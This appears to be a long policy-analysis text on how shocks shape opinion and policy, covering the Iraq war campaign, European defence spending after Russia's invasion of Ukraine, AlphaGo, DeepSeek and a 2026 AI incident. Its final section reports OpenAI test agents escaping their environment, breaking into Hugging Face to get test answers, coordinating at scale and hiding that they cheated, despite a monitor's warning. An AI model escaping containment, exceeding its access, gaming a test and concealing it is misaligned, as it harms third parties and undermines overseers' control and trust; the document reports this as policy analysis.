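The Bush administration began campaigning for war with Iraq in autumn 2002. Amy Gershkoff and Shana Kushner examined 13 speeches in which Bush mentioned Iraq between September 2002 and May 2003. Twelve of them referred to terrorism in the same paragraph as Iraq, and ten in the same sentence. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2008 that the intelligence did not support claims of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

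The claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction had more support from intelligence agencies. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that the agencies judged in a 2002 estimate that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, and that American forces found no such programmes after the invasion. But in August, weeks before the agencies finished that estimate, Cheney had told an audience that there was "no doubt" Saddam had the weapons.

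Scott Althaus and Devon Largio showed in 2004 that the belief that Saddam was behind the attacks predated Bush's campaign for war. It was most common immediately after the attacks, when pollsters suggested Saddam's name, and had declined by the time the campaign began. The campaign did little to raise support for an invasion, which stayed between 50 and 60 per cent in Gallup's polls for most of the next six months, but it probably stopped support from falling further by linking an old policy to the anger people still felt about the attacks. In September 2003, 69 per cent of Americans still thought it at least somewhat likely that Saddam had been involved. Bush acknowledged that month that the government had no evidence of it.

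## Russia's invasion of Ukraine and European defence spending, 2022–2026

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Europeans quickly became more afraid of Russia and more willing to spend on defence, and four years later that willingness had not faded. According to NATO, its European members and Canada spent 2.3 per cent of their combined GDP on defence in 2025, up from 1.4 per cent in 2014. But support for higher defence spending drops when pollsters mention cuts to health care or welfare. The largest budget increases have been in countries close to Russia.

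### What Europeans would accept before the invasion

Mader (2022) shows in *Russia's invasion of Ukraine* that in October 2020 Europeans worried more about the pandemic and climate change than about Russia's territorial ambitions. Only 22 per cent of Germans, 26 per cent of the French and 29 per cent of Britons supported using their country's troops to defend Latvia, a NATO member, against a Russian attack.

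Support for higher budgets was also limited. *In the middle of Zeitenwende*, by Dienes, Weiss and Katsioulis, reports that in autumn 2021 the centre-right CDU was the only German party whose voters favoured more military spending. NATO members had agreed in 2014 to aim for 2 per cent of GDP, but Germany was still spending about 1.5 per cent.

### How before-and-after comparisons work

A simple way to estimate the invasion's effect on public opinion is to ask separate samples the same question before and after it and compare the results. Mader did this with polls from several countries and found that threat perception rose most in Germany, where the share who saw Russia as a serious threat went from 42 to 75 per cent. It rose less in Britain and Sweden, where clear majorities had already been worried.

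Other changes between two polls can distort a comparison of their results. German support for defending Latvia rose from 22 to 43 per cent, but the first poll was taken 16 months before the invasion, and the second worded the question slightly differently. The pandemic had also eased by 2022, so people could pay more attention to other dangers.

If researchers question the same people twice, a change in the results can't come from a different mix of respondents. A large German election survey did this with about 10,500 people, in December 2021 and May 2022. The table shows some of its results alongside those from separate samples. The 18-point rise comes from the German armed forces' annual survey, as reported by Herack (2026) in *(102) Wer verteidigt Deutschland?*.

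| German opinion | Change, in percentage points | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sees Russia as a serious threat | +33 | Separate |
| Would defend Latvia | +21 | Separate |
| Wants higher defence spending | +18 (41% to 59%) | Separate |
| Wants higher defence spending | +26 | Same people |
| Wants a more confrontational policy towards Russia | +16 | Same people |
| Accepts the use of military force in general | +2 (18% to 20%) | Same people |
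| Wants a more confrontational policy towards China | 0 | Same people |

Germans therefore took a much harder line on Russia without becoming more warlike in general or more hostile to China. Attitudes to nuclear weapons were a partial exception. *Hawks in the making?*, which surveyed the same group of Europeans in September 2020 and June 2022, found that they had become more favourable to nuclear deterrence and more willing to see nuclear weapons used. The election survey may also understate the invasion's effect, because Russian troops were already massing near Ukraine in December 2021.

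A third method uses a survey that is already under way when the event happens. Interviewers for Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular survey, spoke to 26,502 people between 21 February and 22 March 2022. If the date of each interview was effectively random, people interviewed before the invasion are a fair control group for those interviewed after it. Other events also had little time to affect the answers.

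The main danger is that interview dates were not random. Suppose that 60 per cent of city dwellers and 40 per cent of villagers favour more defence spending, and nobody changes their mind. If 70 per cent of the early interviews are in villages and 70 per cent of the later ones are in cities, measured support will rise from 46 to 54 per cent. Researchers can adjust for where people live, but not for every difference between people who are easy and hard to reach. This Eurobarometer also had only three days of interviews before the invasion, and it ended within a month, too early to show whether any change would last.

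Esade's *Support for EU defense integration increased after the Ukraine invasion* compares whole Eurobarometer surveys and shows a modest 7 per cent rise in net support for a common EU defence policy in the first survey after the attack. Support had little room to grow, since 78 per cent of EU citizens already favoured the policy in early 2021.

### Finland and Sweden

Opinion changed most in Finland, which has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia and had stayed out of NATO throughout the Cold War. In January 2022 a newspaper poll found 28 per cent of Finns in favour of joining. Polls for the public broadcaster Yle put support at 53 per cent in the last week of February, 62 per cent in March and 76 per cent in May. In Sweden, polls for the newspaper *Aftonbladet* put support at 42 per cent in January, 51 per cent in early March and 57 per cent in April.

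Elite cues alone do not easily explain these figures. Finland's prime minister, Sanna Marin, had said in January that an application to join NATO during her term was very unlikely. A poll had already found a majority in favour when Sweden's prime minister, Magdalena Andersson, warned on 8 March that applying would further destabilise the region. Other politicians in both countries supported membership, so voters had some cues to follow. But the two governments changed position after the public had, the reverse of what Berinsky described in the United States before Pearl Harbor.

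Finland's parliament voted by 188 to 8 to apply for NATO membership on 17 May 2022, less than 12 weeks after the invasion. Finnish governments had kept an official "NATO option" open for years, so the proposal was ready when the policy window opened. Joining required no immediate tax rise, and Finland already had conscription. Finland became a member in April 2023, and Sweden followed in March 2024 after Turkey and Hungary had long delayed its accession.

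### Germany's €100 billion and its debt limit

On 27 February 2022 Chancellor Olaf Scholz told the German parliament that the invasion was a *Zeitenwende*, a historical turning point. He promised a special fund of €100 billion for the armed forces, about twice the annual defence budget, and annual defence spending of more than 2 per cent of GDP. The defence ministry had reportedly proposed a fund of almost the same size during coalition talks the previous autumn.

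The "debt brake" in Germany's constitution limits the federal government's deficit, adjusted for the state of the economy, to 0.35 per cent of GDP. To borrow the €100 billion outside that limit, Scholz's government had to amend the constitution, which required a two-thirds majority. Parliament approved the change on 3 June by 567 votes to 96.

The money was slow to reach the armed forces. The government spent none of the fund in 2022, about €6 billion in 2023 and about €17 billion in 2024. Fighter jets and helicopters take years to build, and a parliamentary committee has to approve every military purchase above €25 million. German defence spending did not reach 2 per cent of GDP until 2024. The effect of the invasion would have looked small to anyone judging it by German spending in the first two years.

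Germany made a much larger commitment after a second shock in February and March 2025, when President Trump quarrelled publicly with Ukraine's president and briefly suspended American military aid. Friedrich Merz, who had just won the German election after campaigning to keep the debt brake, agreed to loosen it. On 18 March parliament voted by 512 to 206 to exempt most defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP from it, with no upper limit. Merz used the outgoing parliament because parties likely to oppose the change had won more than a third of the seats in the new one, enough to block it.

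Public opinion had moved in the same direction. Graf (2025), in *Deutschland in der militärischen Führungsrolle?*, describes a survey of 2,049 people by the armed forces' research centre in April and May 2025. The share who considered the United States a reliable ally had fallen by 21 points in a year, to 41 per cent. Support for higher defence spending had risen by 7 points to 64 per cent, with majorities in favour in every voter group Graf analysed.

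Germany expected to spend 124.7 billion euros on defence in 2026, 25.5 per cent more than in 2025. This is 2.69 per cent of GDP, and the government intends to reach 3.5 per cent in 2029, according to BMVg's *Deutschland investiert in Verteidigung und stärkt das Bündnis*. Because Germany is borrowing for much of the increase, its voters have not had to pay a special defence tax. Future taxpayers will pay much of the cost, as in the United States after 2001.

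### Distance from Russia

At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO's members raised their spending target from 2 per cent of GDP to 5 per cent by 2035. Of this, 3.5 per cent is for armed forces and weapons, and 1.5 per cent is for related purposes such as cyber defence and infrastructure. Spain rejected the new figure, and did so again at the next summit, in Ankara in July 2026.

ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026) shows that countries have moved unevenly towards the target. Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland, which all border Russia, expected to exceed 3.5 per cent of GDP in 2026, as did Greece. Ten allies were only slightly above 2 per cent. Europe and Canada together would provide 42.7 per cent of NATO's total spending, up from 30.3 per cent in 2021.

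Distance is a much poorer predictor of what people say they would give up. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, polled 19,481 people in 15 countries in May 2026. Kobzová and Zerka (2026) report in *Home alone* whether respondents would put defence ahead of other public spending. The next table compares the respondents' answers with budgets, using approximate NATO figures for 2021.

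| Country | Defence, 2021 (share of GDP) | Defence, 2026 (share of GDP) | Putting defence ahead of other spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2.0% | 5.1% | Acceptable to most |
| Poland | 2.2% | 4.7% | Acceptable to most |
| Germany | 1.5% | 2.7% | Majority opposed |
| United Kingdom | 2.3% | 2–3% | Acceptable to most |
| France | 1.9% | 2–3% | Acceptable to most |
| Italy | 1.5% | 2–3% | Majority opposed |
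| Spain | 1.0% | 2–3% | Majority opposed |

Most people in Portugal, about as far from Russia as an EU country can be, also found the trade-off acceptable. Debt may explain the gap between defence budgets and public opinion better than distance from Russia does. ICDS attributes the slow progress of France, Italy and Britain mainly to financial obstacles.

Willingness to fight does not consistently rise with proximity to Russia either. In an autumn 2025 survey of more than 31,000 people, described in Euronews Albania's *Would you fight for your country?*, 66 per cent of Swedes and 64 per cent of Finns said they would fight, compared with 45 per cent of Estonians and 37 per cent of Latvians. Estonia and Latvia have large Russian-speaking minorities, whose answers lower the national figures.

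### Support with a price attached

Support for higher defence spending falls considerably when pollsters mention what it would displace. A survey that the Slovak think tank GLOBSEC (2026) commissioned in May 2026 found that 61 per cent of people in the European NATO countries it covered supported higher defence spending, but only 44 per cent did if it meant cuts to health care or social security. More than a quarter of the support therefore depended on avoiding such cuts. In the ECFR poll, Europeans generally favoured higher spending, but more people opposed putting defence ahead of other needs than accepted it.

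One German survey seems to contradict this. Between July and September 2025, the Technical University of Munich and Leipzig University showed about 1,100 people how the government divided its spending and asked which shares should change (TUM, *Survey*, 2026). Seventy-seven per cent wanted a larger share for defence, and 83 per cent thought the share for social security was too high.

The method probably explains much of the contrast. Social security is by far the largest item in German public spending, and people who see it on a list may think it could be cut a little, but they might object if a pollster asked about their own pension. Respondents also wanted more spent on education (83 per cent) and internal security (85 per cent), and social security was the obvious source of the money. The surveys were many months apart, and by May 2026 the war in Iran had pushed up energy prices and made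 a new economic crisis Europeans' main worry. TUM's result is good evidence that Germans would accept a different balance of spending in principle, but weaker evidence that they would accept a particular cut.

Governments have had mixed success in making real cuts to pay for defence. Denmark abolished a public holiday from 2024 to help fund it, despite demonstrations by tens of thousands of people. In France, François Bayrou proposed in 2025 to abolish two holidays and freeze much other spending while protecting the military budget. Parliament removed him as prime minister that September by 364 votes to 194, although most French respondents to a later ECFR poll said they would accept such a trade-off. Britain cut foreign aid, whose recipients cannot vote in British elections, to pay for its planned rise in defence spending to 2.6 per cent of GDP, as Defence24's *Global military balance in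 2026* notes.

Higher taxes have been less common. Estonia raised value-added tax from 22 to 24 per cent in July 2025, largely for defence, but dropped a planned income tax rise with the same purpose. Voters accept borrowing more readily, at least if countries share it. In the ECFR poll, most voters outside the radical right supported common European debt for defence, including supporters of governing parties in Germany and the Netherlands, two countries that have long resisted joint borrowing. But TUM found no absolute majority for loosening Germany's debt brake.

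Conscription is popular among people who would not have to serve. GLOBSEC found majorities for introducing or expanding it in nine of the ten countries where it asked. In Germany, the research institute DeZIM found that 58 per cent favoured bringing it back but only 23 per cent were willing to serve. In a survey of Germans aged 14 to 29 published by the news service Table.Briefings, only 35 per cent said they would accept compulsory service if too few people volunteered. The law that Germany's parliament passed in December 2025 keeps service voluntary for now, but young men must fill in a questionnaire and attend a medical examination.

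### Has opinion behaved thermostatically?

In Germany, which has the best data, public demand for more defence spending rose as budgets grew, though it should have fallen if European opinion were thermostatic.

| Year | Defence spending (share of GDP) | Germans who wanted it to increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 1.5% | 41% |
| 2022 | about 1.5% | 59% |
| 2024 | about 2.0% | 57% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 64% |

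This is consistent with the model, because the amount of spending that people want can grow faster than the budget. The TUM survey provides rare direct evidence of that amount. Seventy per cent of its respondents wanted Germany to spend at least 3 per cent of GDP on defence, compared with the 2.2 per cent it spent in 2025. Doubts about American protection probably increased the amount Germans wanted just as spending began to catch up. Many Germans may also not have noticed the early increases, because so little of the €100 billion had reached the armed forces.

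The same explanation could apply elsewhere. Between November 2025 and May 2026, opinion moved further towards higher defence spending in most of the countries ECFR polled. The shift was largest in Spain, where the defence budget had recently grown quickly from a low base. Over the same months, the share of Europeans who saw the United States as an ally fell from 16 to 11 per cent.

A better test will come when German spending passes 3 per cent of GDP, probably before 2029. Even then, a fall in demand could simply mean that Germans feel safer. The European Conservative's *Fewer Than One-Fifth of Germans Believe the Bundeswehr is Combat-Ready* cites polls in which the share of Germans worried about a direct Russian attack fell from 52 per cent in September 2025 to 38 per cent in 2026.

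## AlphaGo in China and DeepSeek in the United States

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of Go, a board game invented in China. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that few Americans had heard of, released an AI model nearly as good as the best American ones at a small fraction of the price. Commentators have called both events Sputnik moments, and each country's government published a national AI plan afterwards. AlphaGo probably led China to publish its plan sooner. DeepSeek alarmed investors and politicians, but the US government had already chosen most of the policies that followed and asked taxpayers for very little.

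### Two matches and a plan

AlphaGo beat the South Korean player Lee Sedol four games to one. In May 2017 it won all three games against Ke Jie, the Chinese world number one. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S.* (2017) reported that Beijing blocked live coverage of the match against Ke. On 20 July the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The table shows the plan's main targets, taken from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

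| Year | Intended position | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some areas | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

These targets were ambitious. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) cites a forecast of about 15 billion yuan for the core industry in 2017, so the industry would have had to grow tenfold in three years.

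The venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee, in *AI Superpowers* (2018), popularised the idea that AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment. More than 280 million Chinese people watched the games against Lee Sedol, and he writes that the country caught AI fever "overnight". He notes that the national plan came less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat. According to Ding, two professors who advised on the plan made the same comparison and said the first match had immediately made officials reconsider their strategy. According to an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Sputnik showed Americans that rockets mattered and that they were behind, and AlphaGo showed China the same about AI.

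Kai-Fu Lee invests in Chinese AI companies, so a story of national awakening suits his business. He concedes that the excitement did not quite match the American reaction to Sputnik, but he assumes that Sputnik caused widespread public anxiety. Surveys from 1957 largely contradict that assumption.

### What China had already planned

The order of events is the best test of his claim.

| Date | Event |
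|---|---|
| 2015 | Ten provinces publish 11 AI plans; Beijing starts "Internet Plus", a digital industry programme |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Four national agencies publish a three-year AI plan under Internet Plus |
| July 2016 | The government announces 15 scientific "megaprojects", none of them on AI |
| By 1 September 2016 | The science ministry has commissioned a strategy for leading in AI by 2030 |
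| October 2016 | The White House publishes reports on AI and a research strategy |
| February 2017 | AI becomes the sixteenth megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes its plan |

Ke Jie's defeat can't have started the plan. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) describes a meeting on 1 September 2016, almost nine months before the match, at which experts were already discussing the 2030 strategy.

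The same notice also weakens the rival explanation that China was copying the United States. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* argues that Chinese strategists read the White House reports as a sign that Washington was making AI a national strategy, and that Beijing swiftly followed. Analysts have found many similarities between the American and Chinese documents. But the science ministry had commissioned its strategy before the reports appeared, so the reports probably influenced the contents of the plan more than the decision to write one. Chinese officials could also have anticipated American interest before the reports, because the White House had announced public workshops on AI in May 2016.

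The plan's opening section cites the AI strategies of other developed countries and does not mention AlphaGo. This is weak evidence against Kai-Fu Lee's claim, because a cabinet would be unlikely to cite a board game match to justify industrial policy, even if the match had influenced the plan.

Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, argues instead that Beijing mostly adopted what provinces were already doing to promote local economic growth. The earliest provincial efforts date from 2009, and 14 provinces had published 20 AI plans before 2017. But nine of those plans date from 2016, and some may have been responses to AlphaGo. Zeng's evidence is also better at explaining why provinces wanted AI companies than why Beijing made AI a national priority when it did.

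Chinese companies and ministries had their own reasons to pursue AI. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out that Chinese technology firms had invested heavily well before the government set targets. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) says the science ministry was losing influence and used the government's plan to regain some. It calls the plan "not a moonshot" because it combined dozens of aims, from cheaper health care to better traffic, with little explanation of how to achieve them.

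The engineer Pan Yunhe made the case for a new programme at the time in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016). Pan treats AlphaGo as one breakthrough among several, and gives more weight to the growth of data and sensors and to demand from factories, hospitals and the more than 330 Chinese cities that were trying to become "intelligent". Pan later chaired the plan's advisory committee, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*.

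The megaprojects are the strongest evidence for Kai-Fu Lee's view. The list of them had taken years to prepare and did not include AI, but within two months of its publication the science ministry was seeking a strategy for world leadership in AI. Internet searches for "artificial intelligence" in China also reached their 2016 peak just after the Lee Sedol match. This looks like one of Kingdon's policy windows. Provinces, companies and engineers had proposals ready, a ministry wanted the work, and senior officials came to see AI as urgent because of AlphaGo. China would probably have had a national AI plan without the match, but later and with less ambitious goals.

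### Who paid for China's plan

Beijing left most of the work to local governments. The think tank MacroPolo describes the 2030 goal as a signal to mayors and university presidents that promoting AI would help their careers. More than 20 provinces had issued at least 30 AI policies by the end of 2018, according to the British foundation Nesta. Zeng added up 11 provinces' targets for 2020 and got 344 billion yuan, more than double the national target.

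Nobody outside the Chinese government knows the total cost. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) thought public spending was clearly in the tens of billions of dollars. Later that year, researchers at Georgetown University estimated that AI research and development received $2 billion to $8.4 billion in 2018. The two figures cover different things, and subsidies, investment funds and government purchases of AI products can far exceed research grants. A fund, such as the $5 billion one that the city of Tianjin promised in June 2017, may also spend much less than its announced size.

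Chinese taxpayers therefore paid mainly through their local governments, and some of the money was wasted. Zeng cites a claim that at least 90 per cent of China's AI companies were fakes seeking subsidies, which is too sweeping to take literally but suggests a real problem. Investment in the industry fell by 35 per cent in 2019, and most forecasts put its size in 2020 well below the government's target. Political support for AI outlasted the investment boom. Xi Jinping held a Politburo study session on AI in October 2018, one of the first times that China's top leaders had openly treated AI as a source of national power, according to China Brief (2025).

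### How Chinese experts and citizens see the rivalry

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles on military AI from 1988 to 2022, most of them by officers, defence engineers and academics. Ninety mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined. Interest in military AI began to grow in 2015, after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy for using new technology to stay ahead of China and Russia, and AlphaGo then increased it. The most cited article explains how AlphaGo worked and what armies could learn from it. A co-author, Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University, warned elsewhere that a country that fell behind in military AI might never catch up.

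Very few of these writers discuss reasons to go slowly. Two who do, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, argued in 2022 that adopting AI hastily could bring the army "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". The sample probably exaggerates the enthusiasm, because it includes only articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, and people who choose that subject tend to believe in it. Published articles also can't show what the army says in secret.

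Americans in this debate usually fear losing their lead over China, while the Chinese authors fear that China will never catch up. Loss aversion could explain both fears if Chinese strategists see equality with the United States as their country's normal position and anything less as a loss. But not all Chinese experts want to pursue the same goal as the United States. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng argues that Americans pursue superhuman AI almost as a religious quest, while China sensibly concentrates on specialised products that earn money.

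There is less evidence on ordinary citizens. In 2019 the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss compared five surveys of Chinese citizens, internet users and elites. Respondents leaned towards hawkish views, including support for higher defence spending, and younger people were more hawkish than older ones. The Chinese respondents to Jungherr and colleagues' survey did not, on average, reject a fully autonomous defence system. In none of these surveys did respondents have to accept cuts to schools or pensions, the kind of cuts that put many Europeans off. Some Chinese respondents may also have given answers they considered safe.

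China's official defence budget shows no sign of a shock from AlphaGo, and grew more slowly afterwards than before. It grew by 10.1 per cent in 2015, 7.6 per cent in 2016, about 7 per cent in 2017 and 8.1 per cent in 2018. These figures leave out some military spending.

### DeepSeek and the fall in Nvidia's value

DeepSeek released R1, its rival to OpenAI's o1, on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download and modify the model. DeepSeek charged developers $2.19 per million output tokens (fragments of words) to use R1 through its service, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. By 27 January, DeepSeek's free app was the most downloaded on Apple's US App Store.

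That day Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent and the company lost about $590 billion in value, at the time the largest one-day loss in stock market history. Investors feared that if good AI needed fewer chips, the boom in data centres would end. Many had seen DeepSeek's statement that it had trained V3, the model underlying R1, for about $5.6 million. That sum covered only the final training run, not staff, earlier experiments or chip purchases. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $1 billion on servers.

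Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued that V3 was roughly as good as American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost fitted the usual fall in prices. On this view, DeepSeek had shown that a Chinese company could keep up but had not found a radically cheaper way to build AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* lists articles on two other possible advantages, support from the Chinese government and illegally imported chips.

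The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on 26 January. He had also praised it as a gift to the world because DeepSeek had made it freely available. The next day Trump called it a "wake-up call for our industries". He added that cheaper AI could be good because companies would spend less for the same result, whereas no president had spoken of Soviet rockets in similar terms.

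### Was American policy a response?

Most of the major decisions either came before the market fell or were already under way.

| Date | Decision | Connection with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| 13–14 January 2025 | President Biden limits chip exports worldwide and offers federal land for data centres | Before R1 |
| 21 January | OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announce Stargate, up to $500 billion of data centres over four years | One day after R1, six days before the market fell |
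| 23 January | Trump orders officials to write an AI action plan within 180 days | Four days before the market fell |
| April | Nvidia needs a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls | Probably one cause, along with a trade war |
| May | The Trump administration drops Biden's worldwide limits | No clear connection |
| July | It agrees to allow H20 sales again, and publishes the AI Action Plan | The plan's support for open models may be a response |
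| December | Trump says Nvidia may sell China the more powerful H200 | Runs against the alarm |

Stargate could not have been a reply to R1, since its backers had spent months negotiating it. Trump announced it at the White House, but the money was private. The AI Action Plan appeared almost exactly on the deadline he had set before the panic over R1. It makes more than 90 recommendations, including faster permits for data centres and fewer regulations, both of which Trump had promised before taking office.

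DeepSeek's influence is easier to see in the details. The plan calls for leading American models that anyone can download, and tells officials to test Chinese models for censorship and propaganda. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said on 31 January that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models, and OpenAI released two in August.

The alarm over DeepSeek produced no consistent policy on chip exports. Supporters of export controls argued that DeepSeek would have done even better with more chips, so the United States should tighten the controls. Opponents, including Nvidia, argued that the controls had failed and were pushing China to develop its own chips. Supporters seemed to be winning in April, when the administration tightened the controls and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on H20 chips it could no longer sell to China. But China restricted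 exports of the rare earth metals that American manufacturers need, and after about three months the administration allowed H20 sales again as part of a trade truce. Trump later approved sales of the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

### Public money after Sputnik and after DeepSeek

In the winter after Sputnik, Eisenhower accepted about $2 billion, or 0.4 per cent of GDP, in extra defence spending. The same share of the 2025 economy would be roughly $125 billion. Nothing close to that followed DeepSeek. The tax and spending law of July 2025 gave the Energy Department $150 million for AI models in science. It also let companies immediately deduct the full cost of new equipment. This helps firms that build data centres, but Republicans had wanted that tax break for years.

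The contrast is even greater for basic research. Congress nearly tripled the National Science Foundation's budget in the year after Sputnik. In May 2025, four months after DeepSeek's release, Trump proposed cutting the foundation's budget by more than half, while protecting its work on AI. Congress rejected most of the cut in January 2026 but still gave the foundation slightly less than before.

Private companies did spend far more, though not because DeepSeek had frightened the government. Microsoft and Meta had announced large budgets for 2025 before Nvidia's shares fell, and Amazon and Google announced theirs within two weeks. Executives argued that people would use more AI as it got cheaper, which would raise demand for chips. Investors came to agree, and in July Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

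### Why alarm brought so little sacrifice

DeepSeek did most Americans no harm and gave many of them a free product. Shareholders, chip makers and rival AI companies had something to lose, but the shareholders who waited soon recovered their money. The rocket that launched Sputnik could also have carried a nuclear warhead to an American city, whereas a chatbot that helped with homework was much harder to see as a threat, even though DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China. Several states and federal agencies banned the app from official devices, which put no burden on the public either. Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning imports of Chinese AI altogether, but Congress did not pass the ban.

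DeepSeek's low price also weakened the case for public spending. A huge American effort had been an obvious reply to the Soviet Union, which seemed to have won through a huge national effort of its own. But DeepSeek seemed to have succeeded with little money, so Trump naturally concluded that American companies could spend less too. Those companies already had plenty of capital and didn't need taxpayers to provide it.

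Politicians and executives sent conflicting cues about what to do. Andreessen wanted open models and light regulation, Amodei wanted stricter export controls, and Nvidia wanted to sell more chips. Each treated DeepSeek as proof of what they already believed, much as Birkland's theory of focusing events would predict. But no organised group used DeepSeek to demand a tax, a draft of engineers or a new agency.

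The polls show no sign of a rally effect. Trump's approval in Gallup's surveys was 47 per cent in late January and 45 per cent in February. A RAND survey that spring found that most Americans valued leadership in AI, but without a comparable earlier survey, it can't show whether DeepSeek changed anyone's mind. Most voters in the Change Research poll that March still wanted stricter AI rules.

Congress was no more willing to give up those rules. In the summer of 2025, some Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, arguing that differing state laws would help China win the AI race. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from the budget bill.

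## The Hugging Face breach and the debate on slowing AI, July–December 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. DeepSeek had alarmed Americans because a rival had advanced, whereas this shock came from an American company's own models. The heads of the leading American labs responded by calling for slower development. President Trump refused, saying he wanted to keep the country's lead over China. By early December the two companies at the centre of the debate had agreed to let outside evaluators in, and members of Congress had written three major bills, none of which had become law.

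### An escape from a test

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software and had relaxed their usual refusals to help with hacking. OpenAI (2026) explained that the models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and that the immediate damage was limited.

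The operation involved far more than the one or two agents people had first assumed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents also spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on the test.

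The breach was a loss of control that people had a chance to prevent. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The decision of 27 June fell outside that period, so the public account of it comes from OpenAI.

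### What Washington would accept before July

The federal government had asked little of AI companies before the breach. An executive order in early June invited them to submit their most capable models for cybersecurity testing before release but did not require it, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Officials sometimes went further. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published five days before OpenAI's disclosure, describes two improvised interventions that summer, one over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and one over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

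On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Around the same time, Anthropic's head, Amodei, published an essay to accompany a legislative proposal on testing the most advanced models. By mid-July the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly agreed that outsiders should test such models. Most Americans already thought AI was developing too fast. So when the breach happened, political will in the White House was the only condition still missing for Kingdon's policy window.

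### From disclosure to the Senate hearing

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an unusually automated attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 23 July | News reports say the White House is monitoring the incident |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 AI workers ask Washington for ways to slow development |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |
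| 8 September | The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigns in protest |
| 10 September | Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Van Hollen demand information from OpenAI |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for slower development, and three rivals agree |
| 13 September | Trump rejects the idea |
| 29 September | A campaign group sues OpenAI |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on "rogue AI" |

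The first official response was cautious. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reported only that the administration was following the incident. OpenAI was not legally required to disclose it. California and New York make large AI companies report a safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the legislature first passed would have covered the breach, and blamed lobbying for the change.

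The workers' letter of 28 July asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI research later, if that became necessary. This was more modest than some headlines suggested, and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* stresses that the letter did not call for a pause. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. A day later, Nolan (2026) reported a higher number of signatories in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

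Political pressure peaked in September, seven weeks after the disclosure. In Birkland's definition, the public and policymakers learn of a focusing event at almost the same time, but the facts of this breach came out in stages, and the figure of 700 agents appeared only in late August. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the sponsors of three state AI laws, then called recent incidents a warning shot. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of caring more about beating each other than about safety. Politicians also had good reason to respond because the midterm elections were less than two months away.

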